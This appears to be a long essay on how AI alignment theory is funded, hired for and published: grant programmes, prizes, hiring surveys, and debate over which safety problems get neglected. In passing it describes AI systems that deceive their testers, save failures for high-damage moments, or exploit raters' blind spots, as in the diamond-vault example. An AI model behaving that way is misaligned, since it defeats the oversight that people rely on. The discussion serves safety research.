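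| A capable system will respond strategically to whatever we reward | Economics and game theory | Which incentives and mechanisms lead strategic agents to good equilibria? |
| A system may pursue another goal outside training | Learning theory | How do training dynamics and built-in biases shape generalisation? |
| A system may deceive the people who test it | Benchmark design | How can we measure behaviour that people can't efficiently check? |

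Complexity theory is the best example. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when methods that use people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones have desirable equilibria. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Suppose the right answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, and the judge can check only one. The debaters can first compare their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. After about 20 halvings, one disputed step remains for the judge to check. A complexity theorist can work on this without having an opinion about AI takeover. The open problem is that many real arguments don't divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater might construct one whose flaw neither side can find.

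In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI also asks whether a proposal still works under a different notion of equilibrium, as economists routinely do with their own models. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the work as turning abstract conceptual challenges into measurable tasks, which is a form of translation.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists a hidden optimiser as one possible cause of learning failure, alongside ordinary ones such as changed inputs and badly specified rewards. A typical result in learning theory guarantees that a system fails in at most a small fraction of cases, such as one in a thousand. Over a million decisions, this allows a thousand failures. If they occur at random, most may be harmless, but a strategic system could save them for the moments when they do the most damage. Alignment theorists at AISI recognise this gap. An applicant who proves such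 a guarantee should say whether it covers failures that the system chooses.

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says its authors deliberately chose areas they think the safety community underrates. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its questions focus on debate and other forms of scalable oversight, and says more detail on other subjects will follow. This emphasis isn't surprising, since Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, helped invent debate. Any funder that writes its own agenda will be best at describing the problems its staff already work on.

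How much of the money went to theory? AISI's announcement names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the 60 projects, but gives no count by method. It describes three:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues will model how AI systems adapt to their users and how designers might control what a system remembers. This is economic theory.
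- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method, derived from physics, whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. This is a mixture of theory and experiment.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system meant to have as little agency as possible. This is mainly engineering, although it starts from a conceptual argument.

AISI chose the three projects to illustrate the range, so they can't be used to estimate proportions. They do show that theoretical work can win funding under these criteria, at least when famous professors propose it.

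The announcement promised another round in summer 2026. A later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes.

Figures from other funders don't show theory's share either. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That total includes experiments. If funders labelled each grant as mainly theoretical, experimental or mixed, anyone could quickly calculate the share.

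### Committees, champions and prizes

Funders in this field have used open calls followed by expert review since at least 2015, when the Future of Life Institute distributed about $6 million of Elon Musk's money this way. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes how Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute during the review of proposals and then contributed its own money.

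Two other funders are more accessible to people without a university post. At the Long-Term Future Fund, members of a small committee investigate applications and vote on them. The fund has made many grants to individuals for a few months of work, often based on forum posts and references. This suits conceptual researchers with an online record, but makes it hard for a stranger to compete with someone the committee already knows.

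The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a backer of the Alignment Journal, asks several recommenders to estimate the value of giving each applicant successive amounts of money. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a budget, and donors use the results. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

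The choice of rule matters most for strange ideas. Suppose five judges score two projects out of ten:

| Project | Scores | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd theory | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Sensible extension of known work | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

A committee will fund the extension if it averages its judges' scores, and the theory if it gives extra weight to judges who strongly favor a project. Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision on MIRI resembles the second method. That method works well if the best projects are far more valuable than the typical one and good judges disagree about which they are, but it also rewards applicants for finding one enthusiastic supporter among the judges.

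Prizes avoid some of these difficulties because the work exists before anyone pays for it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the picture looks fine after the diamond is gone, and the AI may know this. As in the argument about raters, the problem is to train the AI to report what it knows when it would get the same rewards for reporting what a person watching the screen would believe.

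The contest's judges checked conceptual proposals without running experiments. Each entrant described a training method, and the judges looked for a counterexample, a coherent story in which the method would produce the wrong kind of reporter. One plausible story was enough to defeat a proposal, so the judges did not have to decide how likely the story was. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved the problem, and the judges gave the prizes to ideas they considered new or useful.

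That comes to about $1,400 per entry, so most of the work was done by entrants who were paid little or nothing. Prizes also need a problem that is already clearly stated, and in alignment, stating the problem is often the hardest part. Prizes can still lead to longer projects, as when Thornley's theorems about shutdown grew out of his entry to a later contest, the AI Alignment Awards. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions if it ever had more money than its researchers needed.

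### An application without an experiment

An applicant who can't promise data can still promise something a sceptic could check. In the earlier argument about raters, suppose an approved answer earns 1 point, raters misjudge a fraction e of questions, and a model that learns to predict the raters' mistakes loses k points per answer for the extra complexity. An honest model earns 1 − e on average, and the predictor earns 1 − k, so training favours honesty only if e < k. This argument takes three lines, but a reviewer can see from it what kind of result to expect and that the difficulty is finding out what determines k in a real network.

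An application built on this might contain:

1. The claim and the worry behind it, in the vocabulary of the people who will assess it, with a sentence on what the restatement leaves out.
2. The smallest case, already solved. Here it is the comparison of e and k.
3. Intermediate results with dates. By month three, for example, the applicant will derive k for a simple class of models. By month six, they will extend the result to models with many possible goals or publish the counterexample that stopped them.
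4. A reason to stop. If k turns out to depend entirely on arbitrary modelling choices, the approach has failed.
5. The decision that a result would change. If e usually exceeds k, developers should spend money on better raters before they spend it on more ratings.
6. Two kinds of referee: someone who can check the mathematics, and someone who can judge its relevance. At least one of them should be a critic.
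7. A budget in stages, so that the funder can pay for the first three months without committing to two years.

Dates and stopping rules also protect the applicant. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate programme, requires grantees to report against performance metrics and attend regular progress meetings. A theorist who doesn't propose suitable measures may be held to the funder's, which are likely to include publication counts.

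A grant-maker, for their part, could ask:

- Who has checked the earlier work for errors, and who has judged whether it matters? The same person can rarely do both.
- What did the applicant and the staff expect the reviewers to say? Write it down before the reviews arrive, as Beckstead did.
- Would a reviewer have reacted differently if the work were valuable? If not, the review can't help with the decision.
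- How many experts did we ask before we found one who was enthusiastic?
- Do any of the results make sense only together? If so, the same reviewer should read them all.
- What could we learn from a small grant within a year, and will we really stop if the answer is bad?
- Are we paying for this research, for past services, or for the message that the grant sends? Publish the answer, because other funders will copy the decision without knowing the reason.

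## Hiring and careers for researchers whose work is hard to assess

A funder unsure about a theorist can make a small grant and stop after a year. An employer also has to provide colleagues, a supervisor and enough work that others can use. Most AI safety employers therefore hire for skills they can test in an afternoon, above all programming. A few now recruit people to work on arguments and proofs, but the best-funded of these employers opened only in 2026.

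### What employers ask for

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly encourages forum authors. In July 2025, its *Join the team* advised anyone who had done interesting independent research, written an insightful blog post or contributed substantially to open-source software to put it at the top of their résumé. The 2026 version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats this almost word for word and adds that about half of the technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier experience in machine learning.

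A forum post doesn't replace the other requirements. Anthropic's 2026 job posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lists significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of empirical AI projects. Research papers are an advantage but not a requirement. All interviews are in Python, and the company wants people who prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to "extensive solo efforts". For its interpretability team, Anthropic accepts a strong research record in any field, but everyone on the team writes code and runs experiments. A good forum post may get an applicant an interview, but someone who can't program will probably fail the interview. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its staff first came to its attention through a post.

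Nonprofits that run experiments have similar requirements. For technical roles, Redwood Research asks for experience with machine learning and software engineering, and it directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and the Constellation Astra Fellowship. In *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI describes the job as choosing research directions, running experiments and writing up the results. It advertises its NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers, so it presumably values applicants who can publish at those conferences.

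Fellowships can take more risks on people than employers can, because they commit to each person for only a few months. The MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) fellowship pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, originally for ten weeks. The PIBBSS fellowship brings in researchers from other fields, such as physics and neuroscience, who study intelligent behaviour.

| Employer or programme | Main evidence | Does forum writing count? |
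|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Engineering and empirical research, then interviews in Python | Yes, as a reason to look at the applicant |
| Redwood Research, technical roles | Experience with machine learning and software | Not among the listed requirements |
| Resolution, philosophy team | A PhD or a record of rigorous research, a paid test and references | Possibly, as part of a research record |
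| US universities | Grants and publications | Hardly |
| MATS | The mentor's judgement, often after an interview | Depends on the mentor |

### Whom safety teams wanted in 2024

MATS wanted to know which kinds of researcher it should train, so in the winter and spring of 2024 its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues divided researchers into three rough types ("yams" is a forum username):

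- **Connectors** are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. The examples include Paul Christiano and Alex Turner. Most of them can also design and run experiments.
- **Iterators** are strong experimenters who quickly test an idea, learn from the result and test the next one.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

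| Organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organisations had the least demand for Connectors, because the founder was typically one already and needed people to carry out their ideas. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did. When the interviewers asked whether an organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". In the comments, a MATS team member described a typical request as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, which would give Connectors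 2% to 3% of the new jobs.

Purely theoretical researchers had even worse job prospects than Connectors. yams and colleagues noted there were few opportunities for theorists whose work did not concern current methods of building AI. They also warned that fellowships might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs available.

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Organisations that don't exist yet can't report vacancies, so such interviews will miss most of the demand for people who start new lines of research. In the discussion of *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, another reader complained that people confuse the help current researchers say they could use with what it would take to solve alignment. If the current plans won't work, more people to carry them out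 won't help much. MATS replied that it was only describing the jobs that existed, and that implying there were more openings for theorists would mislead newcomers.

Another problem is that the MATS team combined its impressions from 31 interviews into a ranking without giving counts, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held each view.

### What changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 more hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. This would help theorists, but interviewees' predictions in 2024 had differed. MATS told a reader who asked that it had not formally checked how well its earlier findings had held up.

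For people with few publications, the most important finding is that organisations put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Organisations told MATS that they had too few senior staff to train newcomers, so they needed to avoid hiring the wrong person. A theorist whose best work is a long forum discussion can get a job without a conference paper if someone the employer trusts took part in the discussion. An equally good theorist who knows nobody is worse off than if employers counted papers, since strangers can at least submit papers.

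Most academic references don't solve this problem. One interviewee said that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so the praise doesn't distinguish one student from another. Employers wanted AI safety mentors to assess each fellow using a standard form that covers research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones), speed, communication and independence. If a mentor has assessed twenty fellows and rated only two of them highly for independence, an employer can learn a good deal from a high rating.

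Employers disagreed about trial periods. Some found that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision to do well. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. A four-week trial suits someone who runs experiments, but a theorist may spend the whole month finding out that a definition doesn't work. The 2024 interviewees mostly agreed that the reliable way to recognise a good Connector was to have several experts talk with them at length, usually over weeks. An employer who wants theorists should probably do the same, even though it takes up senior people's time.

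### Why universities need publications

A university might seem the natural home for somebody who wants to think about one problem for years. But according to the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026), the summary of a workshop held in October 2025, US institutions still rely heavily on grant funding and publication metrics when they assess researchers. The requirement builds up in stages:

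1. **Doctoral admission.** Professors choose students by their letters of recommendation, grades and research experience. In machine learning, many successful applicants have already published. Philosophy departments are more open to forum authors at this stage, because they ask for a writing sample that need not be published.
2. **A postdoctoral post.** This is a temporary research job, often for two or three years. The professor or committee making the appointment looks mainly at papers from the doctorate.
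3. **A first faculty job.** Hundreds of people may apply for one position, so the committee has to shorten the list before anyone reads the work closely. A list of refereed papers is easy to scan.
4. **Tenure.** After about six years, the department asks outside scholars whether the candidate's published work justifies a permanent job.

At each stage, the committee includes people from other specialities who can't judge alignment theory themselves. They rely on a journal or conference having accepted the work, and a forum post has no equivalent. A post's karma is no substitute, since outsiders don't know who voted or why.

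Slow journals make this harder. Suppose a philosopher on a two-year postdoc has a finished paper on the first day and has to apply for the next job after twelve months. If each journal takes three to six months to decide, the paper can go to two to four journals in that time. With a 5% chance of acceptance at each, it has a 10% to 19% chance of being accepted before the applications are due. A good paper has better odds, and less selective journals accept more, but the calculation shows why a young academic hesitates to spend the first year on an idea that may not become a paper.

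Tenure removes much of this pressure, though by then a researcher has spent ten years or more learning to choose publishable questions.

### New jobs for theorists

The largest new employer of alignment theorists is Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June 2026 under the name Sequent. About two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Sequent had become Resolution because a friend's formal verification startup was already using the first name. The founders came from UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks.

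Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in training will keep behaving well in situations its developers can't control. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, automate much of the research with AI, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It also intends to work on agent foundations, the kind of research that Open Philanthropy found hard to judge at MIRI.

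Funding for theory has reached a new scale. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The foundation's four awards to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 totaled about $14.6 million, so this grant is about eleven times as large. The comparison exaggerates the growth in funding for theory a little, because Resolution will spend part of the money on experiments and computing. Its founders also had long records of published research, unlike MIRI's newer staff.

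Resolution's September 2026 job posting, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, shows what one employer looks for in theoretical researchers. The role covers questions such as what it means for a model to be honest, whether "character" is the right thing for developers to try to shape, and which conceptual work people can safely delegate to AI. Applicants need a PhD in a relevant field or a record of rigorous research. They can show their interest in alignment through publications, relevant experience or a clear explanation of why they are changing fields. The ability to design experiments is useful but optional.

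Resolution's selection process is more varied than most academic hiring. It reads a CV and a letter of at most 500 words, then interviews candidates, gives them a paid timed test, and contacts their references. Most capable independent researchers would start at one of two levels, which pay $236,000 and $346,000 a year. Anthropic's alignment science role pays $350,000 to $500,000, and Resolution says it can't match the shares that AI companies also offer.

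These jobs do little for beginners. Resolution has no current plans to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that it may make things worse for them by recruiting the senior researchers who could have trained them. It is asking for ideas on how to create something like postdoctoral positions for young researchers with their own agendas.

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board has listed a "Mathematical Scientist" post in safety research at LawZero in Montreal. Resolution describes two other theory groups, the Alignment Research Center and Simplex, as growing. So the prediction that employers would want more conceptual researchers is starting to come true, but a large share of the new jobs depends on one funder.

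### Careers that went different ways

Two mathematicians entered alignment on the strength of their work in another field. Daniel Murfet, who published in algebraic geometry, gave up the Australian equivalent of a tenured post at the University of Melbourne to lead research at Timaeus, and later helped found Resolution. The Alignment Journal lists Jacob Tsimerman as both a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto and a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. He recently wrote a classification of AI catastrophes with Andrew Critch. OpenAI did not need to evaluate that classification to know that he was able, because he had proved a famous conjecture in arithmetic geometry. Few applicants have a record like that, but a more modest one in an established field is also evidence of ability.

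Vanessa Kosoy took a less academic route. She was a research associate at MIRI, and her LessWrong profile has for years listed the Long-Term Future Fund as a supporter. She has continued her research programme on provable guarantees and now directs AI research at ALTER, a nonprofit. Others have joined the programme, and MATS has included it among the theoretical agendas it supports.

Geoffrey Irving alternated between theory and experiment. He worked on neural networks that prove theorems at Google Brain, then led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He did theoretical work on debate and helped establish RLHF as a standard training method. An 80,000 Hours podcast host introduced him as having done everything from early alignment theory to empirical work. Resolution now cites his reputation as a reason for theorists to join. Alex Turner also moved towards experiments after proving theorems on power-seeking,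 studying how to steer language models by altering their internal activity.

These are anecdotes about people who succeeded. Many others presumably tried the same routes and left the field, and nobody has published a list of them. The biographies also don't show which work persuaded each employer. Dan MacKinlay, for example, has written more than a million words online, but he had also been a research scientist at Australia's national science agency before he began a PIBBSS residency.

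### What each route costs

A researcher whose main work is hard to assess might also take on a side project that outsiders can check, such as a small experiment or a theorem on a topic close to their main interest. If each paper takes as long as the one on the foundations of agency (110 to 150 hours), three a year would use up to a quarter of a full-time researcher's working hours. For a job at Anthropic, the researcher would need an experiment, not just a paper, and practice at programming interviews. A less obvious risk is that the side project attracts all the praise and gradually becomes the main one.

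A researcher whose work is hard to assess can write a paper with an academic, who knows which journal to try and which literature to cite, and can write a reference that a university will trust. The paper's question also has to help the academic's career, and readers may give the better-known author most of the credit. There is little evidence that this works, and the contrast between *Cheating Death in Damascus* and its companion paper is only one case.

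A fellowship of a few months at MATS or PIBBSS can lead to a reference from somebody an employer knows, which employers say they value most. It may also mean leaving a job and moving to another city, with no promise of work afterwards. In 2024 yams and colleagues recommended that MATS choose mainly Iterators, and thought that judging Connectors by short-term output would harm their development. A theorist should therefore ask a prospective mentor what would count as a good result after ten weeks.

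Independent grants allow the most freedom, but they usually last months rather than years, and the researcher has to find the next one while doing the work. They don't come with colleagues either, and the people MATS interviewed thought Connectors improve mainly by arguing with others. Funders in 2024 also preferred proposals that followed existing directions over speculative new ones.

One participant in the discussion of *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* wanted funders to support young people for three years with no fixed plan and little evaluation. MATS replied that this sounded much like a doctorate, which can offer three to five years of near-guaranteed funding with a relaxed supervisor. A commenter objected that this would work only for people who don't care what anyone around them thinks, including the person who funds and advises them.

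## Whether machine learning's norms screen out important ideas

Researchers who need papers to get a job tend to pick questions that lead to papers. If enough of them do this, the rules for accepting papers also influence which problems the field works on. Some alignment researchers believe that machine learning neglects important problems for this reason. Their complaint amounts to an argument:

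1. Machine learning's norms reward work on things that researchers can measure now.
2. Nobody can yet measure some of the important problems.
3. Researchers follow the rewards, and nobody else makes up for the neglect.
4. Therefore those problems get less work than they merit.

People who make this complaint often leave out the claim that researchers follow rewards, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

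The claim about rewards is too strong, because conferences also accept proofs, and NeurIPS lets reviewers count conceptual arguments as support for some papers. A more accurate claim is that the norms reward measurement or proof. ICML's rejection of Ngo's paper for lack of technical work and the 8% acceptance rate of the NeurIPS position track in its first year both support this. Machine learning may not be unusual. Economists don't expect experiments on future technology, yet Jakub Growiec, an economist who has modelled existential risk alongside growth, titled an essay *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. Some reviewers may object to the subject itself rather than to the lack of data.

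Philosophical competence is probably something important that nobody can measure. An examiner can check a proof, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but examiners have no agreed way to mark an answer about what we owe to future generations. Marking would be harder still if an AI were better at philosophy than its examiners, a difficulty that Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, has discussed on its podcast. But a problem can also be hard to measure because it is badly posed. One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a post about how philosophical reasoning works, rarely discussed the subject because they found the concept "so hopelessly broad" that thinking hard enough about anything would lead to it.

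The evidence on whether researchers follow rewards is mixed. Trueblood and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, note that universities often reward prestigious publications and citation counts. They are writing about academia in general, whereas alignment also has funders and employers who read forum posts, and Resolution is now hiring philosophers. Research can also stay unpublished for reasons unrelated to reviewers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish.

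### Dai's argument about hidden problems

In November 2025 Wei Dai went further and argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that work on legible problems can do harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. Dai expects them to hold back an AI system while they can see that such a problem is unsolved, but they will probably release it if the only unsolved problems are illegible. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible doesn't have this drawback, because leaders will then wait for that problem to be solved too. Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

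Suppose ten researchers face a visible problem that needs 40 researcher-years and a hidden one that needs 30. If all ten work on the visible problem, they solve it in four years, and the company releases its system with the hidden problem unsolved. If they first persuade the company that the hidden problem is real, it waits until both problems are solved, which takes a little over seven years.

A few days after readers asked for examples of hidden problems, Dai (2025) listed many in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that "morality is scary". Dai thinks human moral beliefs often come from competition for status, which amplifies fairly random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. An AI that faithfully served such beliefs could do great harm. Another is that if AI gave people control over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, this power might corrupt their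 values, or reveal that their values had been worse all along.

The usual safety tests would miss both problems, because an assistant could be perfectly honest and obedient and still contribute to them. The fault would lie with the people giving the instructions. Researchers could still measure part of the problem of power. A psychologist could give volunteers an assistant that never refuses and observe whether they begin to treat other people worse. This would be informative, but running a space colony might affect people very differently.

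Machine learning's norms matter here because Dai expects problems that leaders can't see to be hard for researchers and funders to see too. In a comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai adds that alignment work at AI companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems, but would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different or who are helping colleagues see hidden problems. The post was partly a reply to someone on the EA Forum who had told Dai that people in the field had little desire for this kind of philosophical work. That person doubted that people in the field would use it in deployment decisions unless its author also found the right people and persuaded them to take it seriously.

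Dai doubts that even the greatest plausible effort would make every item on the list visible to the people who matter, and places some hope in future AI advisers. Another suggestion is to convince leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. This is sensible advice, but it applies equally well before and after any particular problem is solved, so a leader who accepted it would still need some way to decide when to stop waiting.

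### Would leaders wait, and other objections

Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a system even if they could see problems with it. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to release a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe. But a single contract is weak evidence of how leaders would treat far more dangerous systems, and a third commenter suggested as much by saying that current releases just weren't that dangerous.

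A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let h be the probability that leaders would delay release until someone solved the visible problem. Let a be the harm the problem would cause if they didn't wait, and b the harm from hidden problems that the extra time would have prevented. If leaders wouldn't have waited, solving the visible problem prevents a. If they would have waited, solving it removes the delay and costs b. The expected benefit is

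(1 − h)a − hb

which is negative when h is greater than a/(a + b). If the two harms are equal, solving the visible problem does more harm than good only if leaders are more likely than not to wait. If the hidden harm is five times as large, a one-in-six chance is enough. (The calculation ignores any benefit from having the system sooner.)

Dai replied that the argument still works if we replace "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment, such as a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps someone build a biological weapon. This version covers fewer problems, and researchers have to work out which ones companies would delay deployment to solve. Much other safety work probably addresses problems that would not delay it. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but got the idea for the post after feeling uneasy at the news that the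 philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. A commenter replied that a mediocre specification of how its models should behave was very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. If Carlsmith stayed away, the specification would be worse and dangerous systems would arrive just as soon. For work like his, h is close to zero and Dai's objection is weak.

Another commenter worried that problems might be visible because they are important, and that Dai's advice would then send scarce researchers away from urgent work towards "fruitless navel-gazing". This person supported publishing lists of neglected problems but suspected that many of them deserved neglect, and asked for examples of once-obscure problems that were now obviously important. Dai had compared visible and hidden problems assuming they were equally tractable. One reply argued that they rarely are, and that visible problems are often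 easier to work on, because a problem becomes visible when researchers can demonstrate it in a model, and then they can also test solutions.

Dai raised another objection in a footnote, paraphrasing Paul Christiano. Researchers may have to learn to align present models before they can align much more capable ones, so working on a visible problem can be a step towards solving a hidden one. On this view, RLHF was worth developing even if it also made products easier to sell. Dai would dispute how much one problem really depends on the other, and would ask Christiano whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. That question doesn't help where the hidden problem does depend on the visible one, because researchers then have to work on the visible one first.

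John Wentworth, who proposed the selection theorems described earlier, offered a variant. He worried that the methods used on visible problems often make hidden problems worse, and this concerned him more than the risk that progress on visible problems would make people overconfident. His main example was RLHF. The argument about raters shows how this could happen. If raters penalise every mistake they notice, training may leave a model with the mistakes they don't notice, and its developers will see only that it behaves better.

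Wentworth distrusted Dai's version because he found it suspicious to argue against doing something good on the grounds that other people will respond badly. Dai asked why one couldn't worry about both effects, and compared the argument to the familiar one against making AI more capable. Wentworth replied that capabilities research is different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even a dangerous system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth's variant doesn't depend on how leaders respond, so doubts about whether they would wait don't affect it. But it requires evidence that RLHF made hidden problems worse overall, and neither of them provided any in that exchange.

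One reader thought the core of Dai's argument was already implicit in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research. On this reading, the two sides agree that people should work on problems companies would otherwise miss, but disagree about which problems those are. Dai thinks leaders can already see most technical safety problems, while many technical researchers think executives still overlook plenty of them. To investigate this, researchers could ask executives which problems they know about and which would make them delay a release.

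### The case for peer review

Researchers who defend the norms can argue that conferences reject many ideas because the ideas are wrong, unclear or old. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, a machine learning professor who works on AI safety, urged forum authors to publish papers. People outside academia had told him that papers were a lot of work and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. He replied that they were failing to reach strangers with useful expertise, and concluded that their funding should depend on producing work legible to academics. He also suspected that informal publication protects authors from competition, because newcomers have to ask them for guidance. Commenters found it more likely that forum authors thought the formatting wasn't worth the trouble.

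In the comments, David Manheim made the sharpest criticism of forum work. He argued that authors can easily tell themselves they are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that their work duplicates research they don't know about or isn't thought through. He also worried that people who never write a reviewed paper never learn how. If he is right, much of the work that conferences screen out isn't important, and the second premise of the charge covers fewer ideas than its supporters think.

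Another participant had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who complained that the articles had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to tell whether the claims were wrong. One who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning research disliked academic style but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand. Peer review also gives a careful reading to papers that would otherwise get none. A commenter on dynomight's *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* observed that public criticism concentrates on famous work, and that nobody writes LessWrong posts about papers that barely got into a learning theory conference.

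These are impressions, and nobody in the discussion of *Publish or perish* had sent a sample of forum posts to reviewers. Even that would be an imperfect test, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

A researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment objected that conference papers take a lot of time and might not be worth it for everyone. Manheim called this the wrong calculation because publication is a public good. The author does the work and others get most of the benefit, so people will publish less than they should. That is true, but the research an author gives up to write a paper is also a public good. If turning existing work into a paper takes 100 hours, the field gains only if the paper is worth more to other people than what the author would have found out in that time.

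The neuroscience researcher replied that getting results into a machine learning conference could halve the time left for some projects and for explaining them to fellow specialists. He thought the loss would be even greater if someone chose a different project because of the prospect of review. Similarly, he would want climate scientists to spend most of their time improving their models and to discuss them in their own jargon, since plenty of other people like explaining such work to the public. He expected good alignment ideas to reach machine learning through people who already work in computer science departments.

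The two sides agreed more about clear writing. Manheim thought that authors should put more effort into their forum posts, which would make later papers much easier to write, and he fully endorsed starting with a preprint. A preprint has many of the benefits of publication without the effort of review, though it brings less feedback. The neuroscience researcher already wrote accessible posts and talked directly to neuroscientists, and he believed that more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Manheim granted this but called him unusually proactive. A researcher without his contacts or his PhD would find it harder to be taken seriously.

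Most authors probably get the most benefit for their effort from writing a clear post and a preprint. But arXiv's rule on position papers now makes it harder to do both for an author who has only an argument.

### Six ideas that reached machine learning

The commenter who asked Dai for problems that had once seemed obscure could start with these:

| Idea | On the forums | First accepted at a machine learning venue | What carried it |
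|---|---|---|---|
| A trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded | 2019 | 2022, ICML | Experiment |
| Most reward functions favour keeping options open | 2019 | 2021, NeurIPS | Theorem |
| A model may know something that its answers don't reveal | 2021 | 2024, COLM | Experiment |
| AGI trained like present models may learn to seek power | 2022 | 2024, ICLR | Position paper, with small tests |
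| Heavy-tailed errors can make a proxy useless | 2023 | 2024, NeurIPS | Theorem, with measurements |
| Agents with gaps in their preferences would let people shut them down | 2024 | 2025, TMLR | Experiment, with a theorem |

COLM is the Conference on Language Modeling, and TMLR is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In the COLM paper, Alex Mallen and colleagues studied the problem behind the Alignment Research Center's contest. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, and found they could often recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity.

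The dates involve some judgement. The work on learned goals and on keeping options open appeared as preprints at about the same time as the forum posts. Omohundro's informal argument about power is older and didn't come from the forums. A paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, which ICLR accepted for 2023, also looked for knowledge inside language models, so one could date the third idea a year earlier. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation may not count as a version of the argument about inner misalignment, since they test only behaviour, and Ngo now thinks that translation causes confusion.

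With those reservations, the table shows that forum ideas can get into machine learning venues, and that the ones listed took one to three years to do so. It also fits the claim that the norms reward measurement or proof, since even the position paper contained tests of GPT-4.

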